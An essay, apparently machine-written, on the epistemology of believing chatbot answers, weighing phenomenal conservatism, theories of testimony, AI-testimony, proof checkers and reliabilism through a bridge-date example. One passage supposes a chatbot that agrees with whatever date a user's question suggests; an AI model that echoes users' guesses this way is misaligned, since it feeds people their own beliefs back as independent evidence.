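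One reply is to restrict phenomenal conservatism to beliefs that do not rest on inference. This protects the principle, but the restricted principle cannot justify the belief of a user who infers the date from the chatbot's reply. Huemer prefers to say that a fallacious inference can justify a belief, as when a skilled mathematician carefully completes a proof but overlooks a subtle mistake. It would seem irrational for the mathematician to refuse to believe the theorem when he could not name anything wrong with the proof. Chudnoff disagrees, because on his account the belief has only the support its premises transmit, and these premises transmit none.

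The mathematician's case is persuasive, but perhaps partly because his skill and care give him reason to expect his proofs to be sound. The user also faces a difficulty that he may not, because she learned about the fairs from the chatbot, and Huemer's first condition requires her beliefs about them to be justified. If she needed a further premise to get from "the chatbot says the bridge opened in 1931" to the bridge's opening date, she also needs one to get from "the chatbot says the 79th fair was in 2010" to the fact about the fair. The explanation helps more if she has the programme of the 2010 fair and remembers the town's custom. Huemer can then say that she has some justification for believing the 1931 date despite the miscount.

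Moretti accepts the verdict on the mathematician but thinks such justification is fragile. Suppose the user notices that the argument merely *seems* valid to her, and wonders why. She may have followed a good argument, or she may be tired and have missed a mistake. If she cannot rule out error, Moretti says, her belief is no longer justified. If she can, its justification now depends partly on her reasons for trusting her impression, not just on the impression itself. He grants that people seldom reflect in this way, so the problem does not affect most everyday inferences.

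Huemer could reply that the possibility of error does not defeat a user's justification until error seems likely to her. Otherwise a thoughtful user could lose her justification by asking a sensible question about possible errors, while a careless friend who read the same explanation kept hers. But this reply helps only users to whom error does not seem likely, and what they know about chatbots may affect how likely it seems.

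### Going along with a conversation

Inferential seemings may also help the user who asked only for the date. Huemer allows inferences to draw on background beliefs the person is not thinking about. For example, someone comes home to a shredded couch and concludes that the cat did it. She does not consider that cats have sharp claws or that fabric does not shred itself, but these beliefs shape how things seem to her. Similarly, it may seem to the user that, given the chatbot's reply, the bridge probably opened in 1931. Huemer's conditions do not require her to believe separately that the chatbot is a good source.

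This is the most promising explanation of how the chatbot's reply could make the date seem true. But unlike the cat's owner, who knows a good deal about cats, the bridge user has no specific information about how accurate her chatbot is. Something else must make its reply seem to support the date, perhaps the way the conversation feels.

Heersmink and colleagues describe that feeling in users of the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The chatbots refer to themselves as "I" and take follow-up questions, and ChatGPT's words appear one after another, almost as if someone were typing. Users can therefore experience a chatbot as what the philosopher Don Ihde calls a quasi-other, more than an object but less than a person or an animal. With practice, users stop noticing the interface, as a carpenter stops noticing the hammer. The replies are also easy to understand, so the conversation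 flows. Heersmink and colleagues suggest that this flow and the chatbots' human likeness lead some users to trust what they read. They did not test this in an experiment, but they cite research linking trust in chatbots to human likeness.

A sentence can be easy to understand without seeming true. A student who knows that the lecture starts at ten can still easily read "The lecture starts at 9 AM." Heersmink and colleagues describe trust as a willingness to accept what the chatbot provides, but a user can have this willingness, like any disposition to believe, without the answer seeming true to her. If she accepts 1931 because questioning it would spoil a pleasant exchange, she is only inclined to go along with it.

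She might mistake this inclination for a seeming. In *Evidence Is Seemings*, Huemer says that a person who confuses some other mental state with a seeming lacks the justification a seeming would give her. If her confusion is itself justified, she can infer the claim from her belief that it seems true to her, but that inference is her only justification.

A defender could adopt a different account of seemings, one that Tucker associates with Conee and Tooley. On this account, for something to seem true to a person is for her to believe, or be inclined to believe, that one of her mental states is evidence for it. This fits the bridge user, since she is inclined to treat her experience of reading the reply as evidence for 1931. However, Tucker finds it hard to see how merely taking something to be evidence could justify a belief. The account therefore makes it easy for 1931 to seem true, but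 it weakens the reason to think that seemings justify anything.

Human likeness may produce another kind of genuine seeming, that someone intelligent is answering. Blake Lemoine, a computer scientist at Google, was so impressed by its model LaMDA that he claimed it was conscious. If a chatbot seems knowledgeable to a user, phenomenal conservatism gives her some justification for believing that it is, as long as she has no defeater. This could supply the missing premise about the source. But a chatbot can seem to understand a question about when a bridge opened without seeming to know the answer, just as a dinner guest can understand the question without knowing the answer. Her impression also doesn't settle whether fluent text is in fact a sign of truth.

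### How much of the default rule follows

Phenomenal conservatism supports the default rule most clearly when a reader can see for herself that an answer is right. If a chatbot explains why choosing three things from ten is the same as choosing seven to leave behind, she can see that the explanation is correct, and she would be just as justified in believing it if she had found it on a scrap of paper. But people often ask chatbots questions whose answers they cannot recognise as right, such as when an obscure bridge was built.

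For those answers, the reply must seem to the user to support the claim strongly enough for belief. It may seem that way to someone who has had years of good experience with a chatbot, although a critic can then ask whether her experience supports the inference. Another user may read the same reply, notice nothing wrong with it and have no impression either way. Under the default rule, both should accept the answer, but on phenomenal conservatism alone, the second user has no justification for believing it.

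The developer is in an even weaker position. If he passes along thousands of answers without reading them, their contents do not seem true or false to him. The model may seem to him to be a good source, but he would have to infer from this that its answers are mostly right.

A defender of the default rule can extend it to answers that make no such impression by adding a principle like Graham's, under which being told something is itself a reason to believe it. She would then have to show that the principle holds for human speakers and also covers machines.

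## Default trust in testimony and its extension to machines

Testimony, in the philosophers' sense, is anything people tell each other, from a witness's statement in court to a stranger's directions. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, illustrates the dispute over when to believe it with two cases. In one, a friend who has always told the truth tells a woman that the main road is closed. In the other, she hears this from a new neighbour she knows nothing about. Reductionists hold that she needs independent evidence that a speaker is reliable, so she may believe the friend but not the neighbour. Anti-reductionists hold that she may believe either of them unless she has a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the speaker or the claim.

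The bridge user knows about as much about her chatbot as this hearer knows about the neighbour. If anti-reductionism is true and applies to chatbots, she may believe that the bridge opened in 1931 even if she has no sense of whether the date is right.

### Evidence or trust

David Hume, whom reductionists usually treat as their founder, thought that nothing in testimony itself connects it with the facts. People believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, just as they have learned to expect fire when they see smoke. On this view, people have no reason to trust a report from an unfamiliar kind of source until they have evidence that such sources are reliable.

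Elizabeth Fricker, a present-day reductionist, asks hearers to assess each speaker. As DuVall explains her view, a speaker is trustworthy on a given occasion if she is sincere and competent on the subject. The hearer judges this by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker made the claim. A friend who reports seeing flying saucers may be joking, may be delusional, or may have really seen them. Fricker thinks anyone who skips this assessment is gullible. The bridge user cannot tell whether her chatbot had stored the date or only produced a likely year, so by Fricker's standard she should not yet believe the answer.

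Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, argued that if people trusted speakers only because experience had shown them to be truthful, small children would trust least. Instead, children believe almost everything they are told and learn to doubt later. Reid concluded that people have a natural disposition to believe others and a matching disposition to tell the truth. This explains why people trust each other, but it justifies their trust only if natural faculties such as sight and memory deserve trust before anyone has tested them, as Reid thought they did. His argument gives less support for trusting a chatbot, which has no natural human disposition to tell the truth. Developers train models to be honest, but that is evidence about the source, which a reductionist can also use to justify trust.

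C. A. J. Coady, in a 1992 book on testimony, attacked the evidence Hume relied on. Nobody has personally compared more than a tiny fraction of reports with the facts, and most checking means consulting more testimony. Someone who doubts a neighbour's date for the bridge will go to the county archive and read what other people wrote down. If hearers could use only evidence independent of testimony, they would have to give up most of what they believe about history and geography, and even their beliefs about when they were born. This is a serious problem for Hume, but less so for Fricker, who lets adult hearers assess a speaker using everything they already believe, including what others taught them.

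Coady also imagined a community of Martians whose reports bear no relation to the facts, and argued that no visitor could work out what their words meant. If he is right, much of what speakers of an intelligible language say must be true. But his argument does not show that every source is reliable, or that a source is reliable on every subject. A chatbot could use all its words correctly and be right about capitals and chemistry, but be wrong about most little-known bridges.

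### Burge's Acceptance Principle

In 1993, Tyler Burge proposed a principle that would let the hearer believe her new neighbour. According to his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept what someone presents to her as true, if she understands it and has no stronger reasons against accepting it. An entitlement, for Burge, is a kind of justification that does not require the person to have an argument. His case for the principle runs roughly as follows:

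1. An intelligible message that presents something as true is a prima facie sign of a rational source, because making intelligible claims is an exercise of reason.
2. A rational source normally has grounds for its claims and is committed to their truth, so it is a prima facie guide to truth.
3. So an intelligible message that presents something as true is a prima facie sign that it is true.
4. So a person who understands such a message may accept it unless she has stronger reasons not to.

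Lying is the obvious difficulty for Burge's principle, since a liar may be perfectly rational. Burge answers that presenting truths is part of what reason is for, and that people need a special motive to do otherwise. That may be too generous to people who often have such motives, such as salesmen, but the principle lets a hearer who knows a salesman's motives count them against what he says.

Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that Burge's entitlement is partly externalist. Taking people's word must in fact be reliable in normal conditions, although the hearer does not have to show that it is. Anyone who uses Burge's principle to defend accepting AI answers by default must therefore accept this requirement too. Users can believe chatbots without evidence about them only if doing so is in fact reliable.

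Burge originally also made the bolder claim that a hearer's justification for believing testimony can be a priori, meaning that it does not come from sense experience. Suppose Sally has proved that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick so. Rick has to hear her words, but Burge thought that hearing them only triggers his understanding, which supplies the justification. If so, Rick could come to know the result a priori without seeing the proof.

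Anna-Sara Malmgren objected in 2006 that Rick's belief that someone asserted the claim must rest on experience. He could infer it from Sally's having asserted the claim, but he must see or hear her to know that she did. No general considerations could tell him, without experience, that anyone had. Graham replies that Rick uses two separate abilities. He learns that somebody asserted the claim by understanding the sentence, and he learns that it was Sally by looking. Graham concludes that the objection fails because Rick need not infer the first from the second.

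By 2011, Burge had nevertheless given up the a priori claim for a reason of his own. Humans can understand one another only by perceiving sounds or marks, so the reliability of their understanding depends partly on how well they perceive these. He now calls the hearer's justification empirical, though "barely empirical", and still thinks that hearers may by default believe what others tell them. The retraction matters little to the bridge user. Even in 1993, Burge would have counted her justification as empirical, because she needs to know the context to tell which bridge the sentence is about.

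A hearer can be entitled to believe what she is told and still not know it. On Burge's view, as Graham presents it, knowledge also depends on the grounds available to earlier sources in the chain of communication. If Sally had merely guessed that 65,537 was prime, Rick could reasonably believe her and be right, but he would not know it. Similarly, if the chatbot produced 1931 only as a plausible year and it happens to be correct, the user does not know when the bridge opened, even if she is entitled to her belief.

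Whether she *is* entitled to it depends mainly on the first step of Burge's argument. The principle does not require her to identify the speaker, so she need not know who is telling her the date. But intelligible claims are a sign of reason because, until recently, almost only reasoning people could produce them. She knows that a program produced this sentence by adding one likely token after another. This does not prove that the program cannot reason, but she can no longer treat the sentence's intelligibility as the same sign of reason it would be if a person had written it.

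A defender of default trust could say that rational people wrote the training text, so the model's sentences still reflect their reasoning. This argument works well when the model repeats a sentence from a good source. But a model also combines material from many texts, and perhaps nobody has ever had grounds for the resulting sentence. For example, it could make a claim about a particular bridge after training on hundreds of careful, true accounts of other bridges, none of which mentions that one.

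### Whether a chatbot's answer is testimony

The Acceptance Principle covers claims that a source presents as true, and many philosophers deny that machines present anything as true. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this denial to three assumptions. A testifier must intend to tell people something, others must be able to hold her responsible for it, and they must be able to trust her in the sense in which trust can be betrayed. Freiman agrees that machines do not meet these requirements, and proposes a separate category, AI-testimony. An output belongs to it if it meets three conditions:

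- It states a claim, or lets the reader infer one.
- An AI system generated it and delivered it without any other person's direct involvement.
- The reader experiences it much as she would experience a human statement.

The chatbot's sentence about the bridge qualifies, but a recorded station announcement and a text message from someone's brother that a phone reads aloud do not, because a person composed them in advance.

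Classifying the sentence as AI-testimony does not give the user any reason to believe it. Freiman's definition of knowledge by AI-testimony adds only that the claim must be true. Taken literally, this means a chatbot that picked 1931 at random and happened to be right would give the user knowledge. The definition needs another condition to exclude luck, and reductionists and anti-reductionists will disagree about what it should be.

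Even if an AI output is not testimony, accepting it by default may still be rational. Fricker calls automatic station announcements fake testimony, but she does not think passengers lose their reason to believe an announcement when they discover that no one is speaking. That seems right, but passengers usually know that a railway company runs the system and that trains tend to arrive at the platforms it announces. The bridge user has no comparable information about her chatbot.

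Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a chatbot's sentences have no meaning. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on which she has in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every word is like this to some degree. Marks on a screen could belong to many possible languages, and only a speaker's intentions make them part of one. Because language models lack such intentions, their outputs have no meaning of their own. Readers supply what the paper calls ersatz meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced the words, as they might with an ant's trail in the sand that happened to look like a sentence.

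Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge in this way. They ask whether someone who mistakes a chatbot's outputs for assertions loses her justification for relying on them, but leave the question open. The answer probably depends on what her justification was. If she believed the date because somebody had told her, learning that nobody had would defeat that justification. If she believed it because such strings, read as English, usually match the facts, she could go on believing it, but she would be relying on a premise about the source, and a reductionist would ask for evidence of it. The same sentence, "The bridge opened in 1931", would give her no reason to believe the date if an ant's trail had spelled it out.

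Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also thinks that the outputs are literally meaningless, but compares them to props in a game of make-believe. An actor can use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Mallory applies this to a well-known story about ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of delusion. Mallory thinks she more likely knew it was a program, was playing along like someone who cries at a play, and did not want a colleague to watch.

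People can learn about the real world from such games. In Mallory's view, someone who uses a pocket calculator plays a game in which she asks questions and it answers them. She can rely on the answers because they correspond systematically to the results of arithmetic. Friends can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but they will not learn when a bridge opened. Make-believe therefore explains why the chatbot user treats "1931" as an answer, but not why she should believe it outside the game. Mallory says that whether she should believe it depends on the particular chatbot, including its design and training data, and does not offer a general rule.

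Other philosophers argue that the outputs have meaning. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, mentioned in Reynolds's *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), argue that a word's history can fix what it refers to even when a language model produces it. Jumbly Grindrod argues that facts about how a community uses language can settle what a sentence means, even if they do not settle what is in anyone's mind. If either argument is right, the chatbot's sentence can be about the bridge, and the user can understand it without pretending.

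That removes one obstacle to applying Burge's principle, but it does not make the chatbot a good source. Reynolds points out that a system can produce meaningful sentences and still be unable to catch its own new mistakes. Suppose historians discovered last month that the bridge had opened in 1934. A model that finished training before then and cannot search the web may still give 1931. Its sentence still means what it did before the discovery, but the model has no way to learn of the new date.

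The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) focuses more on accountability than on meaning. A person who asserts something stakes some of her reputation on it. Others can ask how she knows, compare her answer with what she said before, and remember if she was wrong. The essay argues that a model's text carries no such accountability. A user can ask a chatbot follow-up questions, but according to the essay, the replies do not come from a mind that has investigated the matter and will go on thinking about it.

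The essay mainly objects to publishing a model's text as if a person had written it, so it matters most for what users do after they accept an answer. If the bridge user tells a friend that the bridge opened in 1931, the friend will assume she has looked into it. She can avoid misleading him by saying she got the date from a chatbot. The developer has more to consider, because customers who read an answer under his company's name may reasonably think the company vouches for it.

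The essay is less convincing as an argument against *believing* the answer. Nobody can question a thermometer, or a diarist who died a century ago, but people learn from both. They usually know something about how thermometers work or who kept the diary, which again is evidence about the source.

DuVall concludes that neither reductionism, anti-reductionism nor a combination of the two justifies believing a claim merely because a language model produced it. DuVall allows that a model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances. This exception does not justify accepting its answers by default, since a user who treats a chatbot as an expert needs some reason to think that it is one.

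### Computers as extensions of reasoning

Perhaps a machine can deserve default trust without being a speaker. Burge argued in 1998 that some computers do, using the four-colour theorem as his example. The theorem is that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that reduced the problem to 1,834 graphs, which are networks of points and lines that represent maps. They used a computer to check these graphs because the work was far too long to do by hand.

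The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians therefore knew the theorem only through a kind of experiment. In his view, they relied on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results, which they could know only from experience. His position resembles reductionism about testimony, since both require evidence about the source.

Burge thought that mathematicians did not need this premise. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof who remembers proving a lemma, or minor result, the day before can use it without first testing her memory. The proof she remembers supports the lemma, not a statistic about how often her memories are right. But if she reads the temperature from a thermometer, she goes beyond reasoning and relies on an instrument. Burge held that people may trust the resources they reason with, such as memory, until they have grounds for doubt,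 and that a computer can be one of these resources.

Appel and Haken's program is a good candidate for default trust because it checked the graphs just as they would have done, only faster and without getting tired. At any moment they could in principle have said which graph it was checking and which step it was carrying out. A program that people can follow in this way is mathematically transparent. On Burge's view, Appel and Haken were entitled to accept its result as long as they had no reason to think the computer was malfunctioning.

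This entitlement resembles the default rule, but Appel and Haken could claim it only after designing the procedure and testing the program to make sure that it did what they intended. A defender of Burge can say that the tests only established that the computer was doing their reasoning, and that the reasoning supported the theorem. Even so, Appel and Haken knew far more about their program than the bridge user knows about a chatbot she installed this morning.

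### Opaque models and proof checkers

Burge's argument does not carry over easily to language models, because nobody can follow their work in this way. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes between knowing what procedure a system follows and seeing how its code carries it out. Appel and Haken could do both. Engineers understand how training adjusts a neural network's weights, but they generally cannot tell from the finished weights how the network gets from a question to its answer.

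Suppose a mathematician trains a network to recognise graphs that need no more than four colours. She tests it on new graphs, and it gets every one right. She then gives it the 1,834 graphs, and it classifies all of them as needing no more than four colours. This is strong evidence for the four-colour theorem, but she trusts it as she would trust a thermometer reading, because of the instrument's record. She does not know how the network produces its answers, so she cannot say that it has done her reasoning for her, and Burge's entitlement does not cover the result.

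A user doesn't have to trust an AI's answer if she can check it herself. In 2023, researchers used a language model to write programs that search for cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line. In one eight-dimensional problem, the largest known cap set had 496 points, and the model's programs found one with 512. Mathematicians could verify the new set directly, so they did not have to trust the model.

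A proof checker is a program that can check proofs too long for any person to check. It reads a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow by an explicit rule, and confirms that the proof starts from accepted axioms and applies each rule correctly. If the checker is simple enough, it is transparent in the same way as Appel and Haken's program. Someone could say, for example, that it has reached inference 15,435 and is confirming that B follows from "A" and "if A, then B".

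By Burge's reasoning, mathematicians can then accept that the proof is correct, even if nobody understands how the model found it. They are trusting the checker, so the model could be a poor source on everything else. In 2026, AI systems have proved open conjectures in research mathematics, and some of these proofs come with Lean versions that a computer has checked. A mathematician who wants to know whether such a theorem is true can run the checker without deciding whether models deserve trust.

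Tanswell and Berg are less optimistic in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, where they argue that a language model's proofs cannot provide proper mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes. A model learns from a finite number of examples, which always fit more than one general pattern, so it may have learned a pattern that matches addition in every case so far but will differ from it later. It might, for instance, treat 2 + 2 as 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof. The problem comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, who asked what makes it true that someone is following one rule rather than another that fits everything she has done so far.

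Tanswell and Berg argue that although people also learn from finitely many examples, they share a biology and a culture and have long experience of agreeing on how to extend those examples to new cases, whereas models are known to go wrong in strange ways. They compare a reliable model to the Miller–Rabin test, a quick test of whether a large number is prime. Repeating the test can make the probability of a mistake as small as desired, but it does not prove that the number is prime.

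They also doubt that checking solves the problem. People are bad at staying alert for rare mistakes, so human checking may become harder as models improve. A model can also make a mistake in a routine passage where no competent mathematician would, and where a reader would not think to look. If a model translates an ordinary proof into Lean's formal language, the translation might change what the theorem says or make it trivial, and Lean could then approve a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

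Mathematicians can reduce the risk of a bad translation by reading the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof. If the statement and definitions match what the mathematicians intended, it does not matter whether the model has some strange concept of addition, because the checker will reject any step that does not follow. Tanswell and Berg have a stronger case against relying on a model's informal proof, or on a formal version whose statement nobody has read.

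Their conclusion also leaves room for ordinary justification, since they accept that a good enough record could make people almost certain of a model's results. The bridge user does not need a proof, or anything close to certainty, but she lacks the evidence of reliability that a good record would provide.

She cannot use a proof checker either, because a bridge's opening date does not follow from any axioms. If her chatbot cites a web page, another program could confirm that the page contains the year 1931, but the page might be wrong or describe a different bridge.

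## The demand that the source be reliable in fact

The arguments about testimony repeatedly depended on the premise that the bridge user's chatbot is a good source on bridges, and she has no evidence for it. Reliabilists require this premise to be true, but they do not require her to know that it is. Her belief that the bridge opened in 1931 can be justified, although she knows nothing about the chatbot's record, as long as the opening dates it gives are mostly correct. If they are mostly wrong, the fact that the answer seems right to her does not justify her belief.

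### Goldman's process reliabilism

The best-known version of the theory is in the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He argues that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation are bad ways of forming beliefs because they often lead to error, while sight, memory and sound reasoning are good ones because they mostly lead to the truth. He thinks this also explains why some beliefs are more justified than others. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far off, because distant glimpses mislead people more often.

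Reasoning needs separate treatment, since even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman calls a process that starts from other beliefs conditionally reliable if enough of its conclusions are true when the beliefs it starts from are true. His theory then has two main clauses:

1. If a belief results directly from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs, it is justified.
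2. If a belief results directly from a process that starts from other beliefs and is at least conditionally reliable, and those other beliefs are justified, it is justified too.

In this first version of the theory, no other beliefs are justified.

The bridge user reads the reply, comes to believe that the chatbot says the bridge opened in 1931, and infers that it did. She reads well, so her belief about what the chatbot says is justified. Her inference is conditionally reliable if bridges usually did open in the years the chatbot gives, whether or not she believes that they did. Reliabilism therefore does not need a premise like Pollock's about ornithologists, as long as people who infer the fact from this kind of report are usually right. If she instead forms her belief about the date directly from the words on the screen, the first clause applies, and her justification depends on the same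 proportion of correct answers.

Goldman decides, "with some hesitation", to count only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process that forms a belief. The chatbot is then outside the process, but its accuracy still matters. Beddor (2026) points out in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that sight would be unreliable in a world full of mirages and optical illusions. Believing a chatbot is likewise unreliable if the chatbot is usually wrong, whether we count the chatbot as part of the process or as part of the reader's surroundings.

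How often a reader ends up with true beliefs also depends on her ability to spot mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a reader who knows the subject rejects 12 of the wrong answers and 4 of the right ones because they look odd to her. She believes the other 84, of which 76, or about 90 per cent, are true. A reader who cannot spot mistakes believes all 100 answers and is right 80 per cent of the time. The engineer who recognised wrought iron in a photograph can filter answers about bridges in this way, but 1941 would have looked just as plausible to the bridge user as 1931, so the accuracy of her beliefs depends almost entirely on the model's accuracy.

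It is also hard to decide how narrowly to describe the process. Believing chatbots in general may be reliable even when believing a particular chatbot about little-known bridges is not. This is an example of the generality problem.

Long chains of reasoning are also a problem. Suppose the user gets the opening date from the chatbot, then asks who was county engineer that year, then which firm he had worked for, and so on through five answers. If each answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right and one mistake makes every later answer wrong, her final belief has only about a 59 per cent chance of being true (0.9⁵). Goldman's second clause would still count it as justified, because each step is reliable enough. He accepts this because he wants to describe the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about such cases. He suggests that a stricter theory could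 avoid the result.

### Reasons for doubt

Reliability alone is not enough for justification, as Goldman himself shows. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and later developed pseudo-memories. Jones ignores them and keeps believing his memories. His beliefs no longer seem justified, even though his memory is reliable.

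Goldman therefore adds that a belief is justified only if the believer has no other reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. He has in mind processes such as recalling the evidence she already has and working out what follows from it; she need not collect new evidence. If a librarian whom the user trusts has told her that the chatbot is hopeless on bridges, she can no longer justifiably believe the answer, even if the librarian is mistaken. Reliabilists and defenders of the default rule agree about this case.

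Goldman's condition gives the wrong result in some cases where a warning turns out to be mistaken. In one of Beddor's examples, Dina sees a sculpture that looks red. Steph, who works at the museum, tells her that it is white and lit by hidden red lights. The curator then explains that Steph is thinking of another exhibit. Dina can surely go back to believing that the sculpture is red. But trusting Steph is still a generally reliable process available to her, and using it would make her give up the belief, so the condition wrongly counts the belief as unjustified. One could require only that she use the processes she *ought* to use, but Goldman wanted to explain justification without relying on ideas like "ought".

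### The walnut tree

Phenomenal conservatism has no requirement about what causes a seeming, so its critics give examples in which the cause is bad. The walnut tree mentioned earlier comes from Markie's *The Mystery of Direct Perceptual Justification* (2005). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a brain malfunction makes it seem to the man looking at the tree that it was planted on a particular date. If he has no reason to doubt the experience, phenomenal conservatism gives him some justification for believing the date.

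Huemer replies that ordinary people have defeaters for such beliefs and that the experience is hard to imagine. He also suspects that our judgements about such cases are really about more familiar ones. On this account, we think the man is unjustified because anyone we met who claimed to see planting dates would be.

That is a fair reason to distrust a quick verdict on the walnut tree. But it also means Huemer can't use the case either, because a judgement in his favour would be about the same strange situation. A reliabilist can explain the verdict without relying on how easily people imagine the case, because a brain malfunction that produces dates at random is an unreliable process and so can't justify a belief.

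### Jill, Jack and the gold prospectors

In an example from Susanna Siegel, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry. When she meets him, this belief makes his face look angry to her, though others would see nothing unusual in it. She does not know that her belief has affected what she sees, and takes his expression as confirmation. Phenomenal conservatism implies that the look of his face gives her some justification for believing that he is angry. Siegel objects that a groundless belief would then help to justify itself.

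Philosophers call this kind of influence on perception cognitive penetration. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception and Epistemic Justification* adds a version in which a furious email from Jack gives Jill a good reason for her initial belief. If the email makes her see anger in his face, and she treats his face as further evidence, she seems to count the email twice. Moretti, in *Cognitive Penetrability*, doubts that phenomenal conservatives must accept this extra support when Jill has no idea whether the appearance is independent of her belief. The original case does not depend on whether he is right.

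Suppose a user has a groundless hunch that the bridge opened in 1931 and asks a chatbot, "It opened in 1931, didn't it?" The chatbot tends to agree with whatever date a question suggests, so it says yes, and the date now seems right to her. Her hunch has affected the chatbot's reply rather than her eyesight, but like Jill, she mistakes an effect of her own belief for independent evidence.

Defenders of phenomenal conservatism have several replies to Jill's case. Skene suggests that Jill is irrational but her belief is rational, and that critics confuse the two. Tucker thinks that her belief is justified, but that she deserves blame and lacks something else that knowledge requires. Huemer compares her to someone who hallucinates because of something she did earlier, without realising it. On his view, both have to go by what they now seem to see.

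Huemer's comparison helps explain why we would not expect Jill to distrust her eyes. But she has learned nothing about Jack's mood from looking at him, since she would have seen anger whether or not his face showed any. It is hard to see how such an experience could bring her closer to the truth about him.

Whether beliefs affect perception in this way is disputed. Some early microscopists believed that sperm cells contained tiny, fully formed organisms and reported seeing them. Their belief may have changed what they saw, or they may only have misdescribed it. Moretti explains that phenomenal conservatives cannot leave the question to psychologists, because they hold that their principle is true a priori. Even a merely possible rational person whose seemings failed to justify beliefs would therefore be a counterexample.

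Jack Lyons, a reliabilist, argues that Jill's belief is unjustified because the process that produced it is unreliable. The process started with a groundless belief, and looking at Jack's face could not correct it. But Lyons accepts some influences of the mind on perception. He imagines a walker whose fear of snakes makes snake shapes stand out, so that he spots even well-camouflaged snakes. If the fear makes his perception more reliable, it can improve his justification.

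Moretti's version of another case from Markie shows the difference. A pebble looks like gold to two prospectors, Gus and Virgil. It looks that way to Gus because he has spent years learning to recognise gold, and to Virgil because he longs to be rich. If neither has a defeater, phenomenal conservatism gives each of them some justification, whereas Lyons can say that only Gus's belief comes from a reliable process. A defender of phenomenal conservatism can answer that Gus also remembers his many successes, which give him additional justification. That explains why Gus's belief is better justified, but Virgil still has some justification because of his longing.

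Two readers could see a chatbot give 1931 as the date of a bridge and both feel that it is right. One is a historian who has studied hundreds of similar bridges, and the other is a resident who wants her town's bridge to be older than the one in the next town. Lyons could give weight to the historian's feeling but not to the resident's. The resident might still be justified in believing the chatbot if it is accurate, but her feeling would add nothing to that justification.

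### Adding a condition to phenomenal conservatism

Someone who is convinced by these cases may still think that seemings matter. She can keep them and restrict the principle:

If it seems to a person that p, *she stands in relation R to p*, and there are no defeaters, then she has at least some justification for believing that p.

R stands for whatever the critic thinks a bare seeming lacks. A reliabilist can say that a person stands in R to p if a reliable process produced her belief that p. The restricted principle then gives Gus some justification for believing that the pebble is gold, but gives Virgil, Jill and the man at the walnut tree none for their beliefs.

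Huemer's self-defeat argument also applies to this principle, because he thinks a source's reliability plays no part in why people believe things. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, he says that how things appear is normally the only immediate cause of a belief. The bridge user would believe 1931 even if her chatbot were unreliable, as long as the reply and everything else seemed the same. If reliability is part of what justifies beliefs, and no belief is based on it, then by Huemer's reasoning no belief is justified, including the critic's belief in her restricted principle.

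Markie answers that R may be a background condition. Such a condition must hold for a seeming to justify a belief, but it is not part of the justification, so the belief need not be based on it. Huemer's own principle appears to contain a condition of this kind, the absence of defeaters. A user who believes the bridge opened in 1931 because it seems so to her does not also base her belief on the absence of a plaque giving the date as 1934. Huemer can reply that defeaters depend on how things appear, whereas reliability does not. That is a real difference, but the user still does not base her belief on the absence of a plaque.

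Markie's answer therefore seems to protect the restricted principle from Huemer's charge of self-defeat. But it does not show that reliability is one of the background conditions. The critic still has to establish that from cases like Jill's.

Huemer also challenges critics to name a relevant difference between seemings that justify and seemings that do not. He uses this challenge effectively against BonJour, who thinks that each conscious state includes an infallible awareness of itself, but allows that people can misjudge their own states and still be justified. Huemer argues that the infallible awareness cannot justify such a mistaken judgement, because it was an awareness of something else, so only the judgement's seeming true could justify it. A reliabilist can reply that the judgement is justified because it came from a generally reliable process, since people are mostly right about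 their own conscious states.

### Mixed views

Michael Bergmann combines seemings with an external condition. When someone holds a ball, the feeling in her hand makes it seem to her that something hard and round is there, so she believes it. Bergmann thinks the belief is justified only if the seeming is a fitting response to the feeling. If the smell of flowers made it seem to her that she was holding a ball, the response would be unfitting and her belief unjustified, even if she had no idea that anything was wrong. Bergmann does not regard the mismatch as a defeater, because a defeater removes justification and this belief never had any.

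Which responses are fitting could vary between species. Thomas Reid remarked that nobody can say why a smell could not have indicated hardness, as a certain feeling does for us. Bergmann leaves open what makes a response fitting so that people with different externalist theories can accept his view. A reliabilist can say that fitting responses are those that usually lead to true beliefs, while another externalist can say they are the responses a properly working mind would have.

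These two accounts could give different results for a chatbot's answer. A reader's mind may be working properly when a clear sentence makes a date seem probable, but if the chatbot is inaccurate, claims that seem probable in this way will often be false.

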